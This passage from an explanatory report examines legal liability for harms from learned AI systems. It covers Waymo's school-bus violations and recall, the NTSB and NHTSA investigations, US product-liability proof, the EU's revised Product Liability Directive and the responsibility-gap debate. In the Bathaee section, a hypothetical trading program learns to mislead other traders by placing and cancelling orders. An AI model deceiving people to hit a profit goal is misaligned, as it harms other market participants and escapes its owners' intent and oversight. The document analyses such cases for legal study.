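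Waymo also met the school district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). This suggests the company wanted more data about bus lights, but it is not evidence that missing data caused the violations.

Waymo's fix made its cars prioritise staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. This corrected the design decision, but Waymo did not say whether the fix also changed the faulty predictions. The company installed it between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation", according to the recall report. The report does not include the number of tests, the pass mark or the results.

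Data from the road could have provided a stronger check. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). If there were 3,000 a week, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault over about seven weeks would amount to one for every 1,750 encounters. If the fix had no effect, another 5,250 encounters, or just under two weeks of driving, would lead to about three citations on average, with about a 5% chance of none. Two weeks without a citation would therefore be good evidence of an improvement, provided that people were still recording violations as carefully as before.

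But CBS News reported at least four more violations between the update and January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation.

A further violation can have a different cause, so it does not necessarily mean that the fix failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

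A person made the immediate mistake, but the car had needed help with a bus that was flashing red lights in clear daylight. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the car needed help. The reason might be the network's training, a rule that requires confirmation, or both. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. NHTSA also plans to determine what caused the later incidents.

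Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Few school buses run during the summer holidays, which fall within this period, but Waymo's vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times a week during term, so the lack of citations still suggests a real improvement. It does not show which of Waymo's changes was responsible.

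### What a claimant has to prove

Accident investigators look for ways to prevent future accidents, while courts decide who should pay for the harm. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. An injured person may therefore have to obtain the logs and test results separately.

A product liability claimant generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. For a design defect, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. In a case like Tempe, the claimant could argue both defect and causation without explaining the wrong labels. They could argue that the manufacturer should have left the original emergency brakes on, and use a simulation to show that the brakes would probably have prevented the death.

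US courts can sometimes infer from an accident that a product was defective. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, supports this inference when a defect ordinarily causes that kind of accident and other causes do not fully explain it. If a car accelerates into a wall on an empty road, the claimant may not have to identify the faulty part.

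In US civil cases, the claimant usually has to show that causation is more likely than not. Suppose an update to a device that reads medical scans raises its failure rate from 1 in 100,000 uses to 4 in 100,000, with the same kinds of patients. The old version would have avoided at least three of every four of these failures, so without other evidence, it is at least 75% likely that the update caused a particular failure. If the scan from that failure was kept, running the old version on it tests this more directly. In either case, a court can reach a conclusion without knowing which training scan was responsible.

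Training evidence becomes important when the claimant alleges that the training data was the defect. In the earlier example, a device missed a tumour after training on 200 mislabelled scans. Experts could retrain it 20 times with the original labels and 20 times with corrected ones. If it found the tumour in 3 of the first 20 runs and 18 of the second 20, this would be strong evidence that the labels affected the result. But the claimant would need the manufacturer's data and a lot of computing power. It would usually be easier to argue that the device was less safe than patients could expect, or that better testing would have revealed the problem.

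If a manufacturer wants the company that labelled the scans to share the cost, it may have no such alternative. It has to show that the labels contributed to the error. If two suppliers made the same mistake and either set of labels was enough to cause the error, removing one set would change nothing, as with the identical training examples earlier. Under the retraining test, neither supplier would then seem responsible, so a court would need another rule for dividing responsibility.

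### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has changed its product liability rules partly because claimants struggle to prove how complex products failed. Before the reform, a Council of the European Union document described difficulties in gathering evidence as products became more technically complex, including for claims about AI. The new rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985.

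The new directive counts software as a product. Recital 13 treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The recital also excludes information from the definition of a product, so a company that supplies only training data may fall outside these rules.

Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps them in two main ways. First, under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. For a learned component, the evidence could include logs, test results, earlier versions and training records. The order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it probably could not make the defendant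 run retraining experiments, and it could not recover deleted checkpoints.

The directive also requires courts to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them. Courts must presume a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Chambers' *Defective by design* calls the disclosure presumption a powerful incentive for manufacturers to cooperate. Once a claimant has established a defect, courts must presume that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.

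Another presumption applies when a claimant faces "excessive difficulties", particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. This could make a large difference in countries such as Germany, where courts normally require more certainty.

Recital 48 gives the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make the link harder to prove. Someone injured by a learned component can therefore benefit from the presumption without having an expert explain its weights.

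Under these rules, tracing may sometimes be more useful to manufacturers, which hold the training records and can challenge the presumption. Suppose a patient shows that mislabelled scans probably caused a missed tumour. If the manufacturer retrains the device with the right labels and it still misses the tumour almost every time, the mislabelled scans are unlikely to have been the cause. But the manufacturer would still have to answer a broader claim that the device was unsafe.

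Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect came from a software update within their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update or continued learning substantially modifies a product, the directive treats the modified version as newly placed on the market. A carmaker could therefore be liable for a faulty update even if nobody could tell which part of the retraining caused the fault.

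Manufacturers may also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was in their control, though countries can restrict this defence. It would probably not cover a failure that careful testing would have revealed, even if nobody could explain what in the training caused it.

According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must implement it in national law by 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update may bring one under the new rules. Member states generally cannot make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, so the main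 differences between countries should come from court procedure and the few choices the directive leaves open.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, covered fault-based claims and dealt more directly with the link between conduct and an AI system's output. Courts would have presumed this link if the claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the output had caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year.

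The withdrawal matters most for harms that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not, for example, the income a person loses when recruitment software wrongly rejects them. That person has to rely on other laws, such as anti-discrimination laws, or on national rules about fault.

### The responsibility gap

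Some writers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what learning systems do. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer decides how it works and the operator decides how to use it, so one or the other is usually responsible. But a learning machine can change its own rules through experience. Matthias argues that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer or the operator if neither can predict or control what the machine will do.

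This argument applies best to machines that keep learning after release. If a model's weights are fixed, the manufacturer can test it before release, and may know that it fails in about 1 case in 10,000 without knowing which cases. The manufacturer can then decide whether that risk is acceptable and what protection to add. It has less control than a programmer has over an ordinary program, but enough that it can be blamed for a bad decision to release the model.

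*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argues that opaque systems cause problems for legal tests of foreseeability and intent. Courts often limit liability to consequences that a defendant could reasonably foresee, but developers may be unable to foresee what a system will learn to do. Some laws also depend on what a person intended. Suppose a developer trains a trading program only to make a profit, and it learns to mislead other traders by placing and canceling orders. A prosecutor may be unable to prove that anyone intended to manipulate the market.

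Bathaee proposes a sliding scale that relaxes the tests of intent and causation when a system is opaque or acts with little human supervision, and keeps them closer to their usual form when people understand and supervise it. This would reduce the legal advantage a company gets from using a system that nobody can explain. He opposes both strict liability for every harm and general transparency requirements.

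Others reply that responsibility depends on the duties people have, not on whether they can explain each output. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that any gap in responsibility would come from human choices about accountability rather than from the technology's complexity. A legislature can require a developer to check its training data, a carmaker to test each update, and an operator to monitor the system and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. If a company neglects one of these duties and someone is hurt, a court can ask whether proper care would probably have prevented the injury.

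The Tempe crash supports this reply. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels, but foreseeability in law generally concerns the kind of harm, not every step that leads to it. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. The company could foresee that its software might fail to recognise a jaywalker, and it could have left the car's original automatic braking on or put a second operator in the car. These failures were enough to assign responsibility without tracing the labels to any training data.

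The reply is weaker where the law depends on intent. A duty to monitor the trading program would let a regulator punish carelessness, but that is a different offence from deliberate manipulation. Similarly, strict liability can compensate a victim but doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame, which was Matthias's main concern.

It can also be hard to say what counts as proper care during training. A court cannot reasonably blame a developer for combining two harmless-looking datasets if the developer could not have known that together they would cause a dangerous behaviour. The court can still ask whether the developer tested the finished model, limited what it could do, watched for failures and kept a version to return to. Courts can apply these duties even when the training cause is unknown, and an injured person can usually find out whether a company fulfilled them far more easily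 than they can find out which data caused the output.
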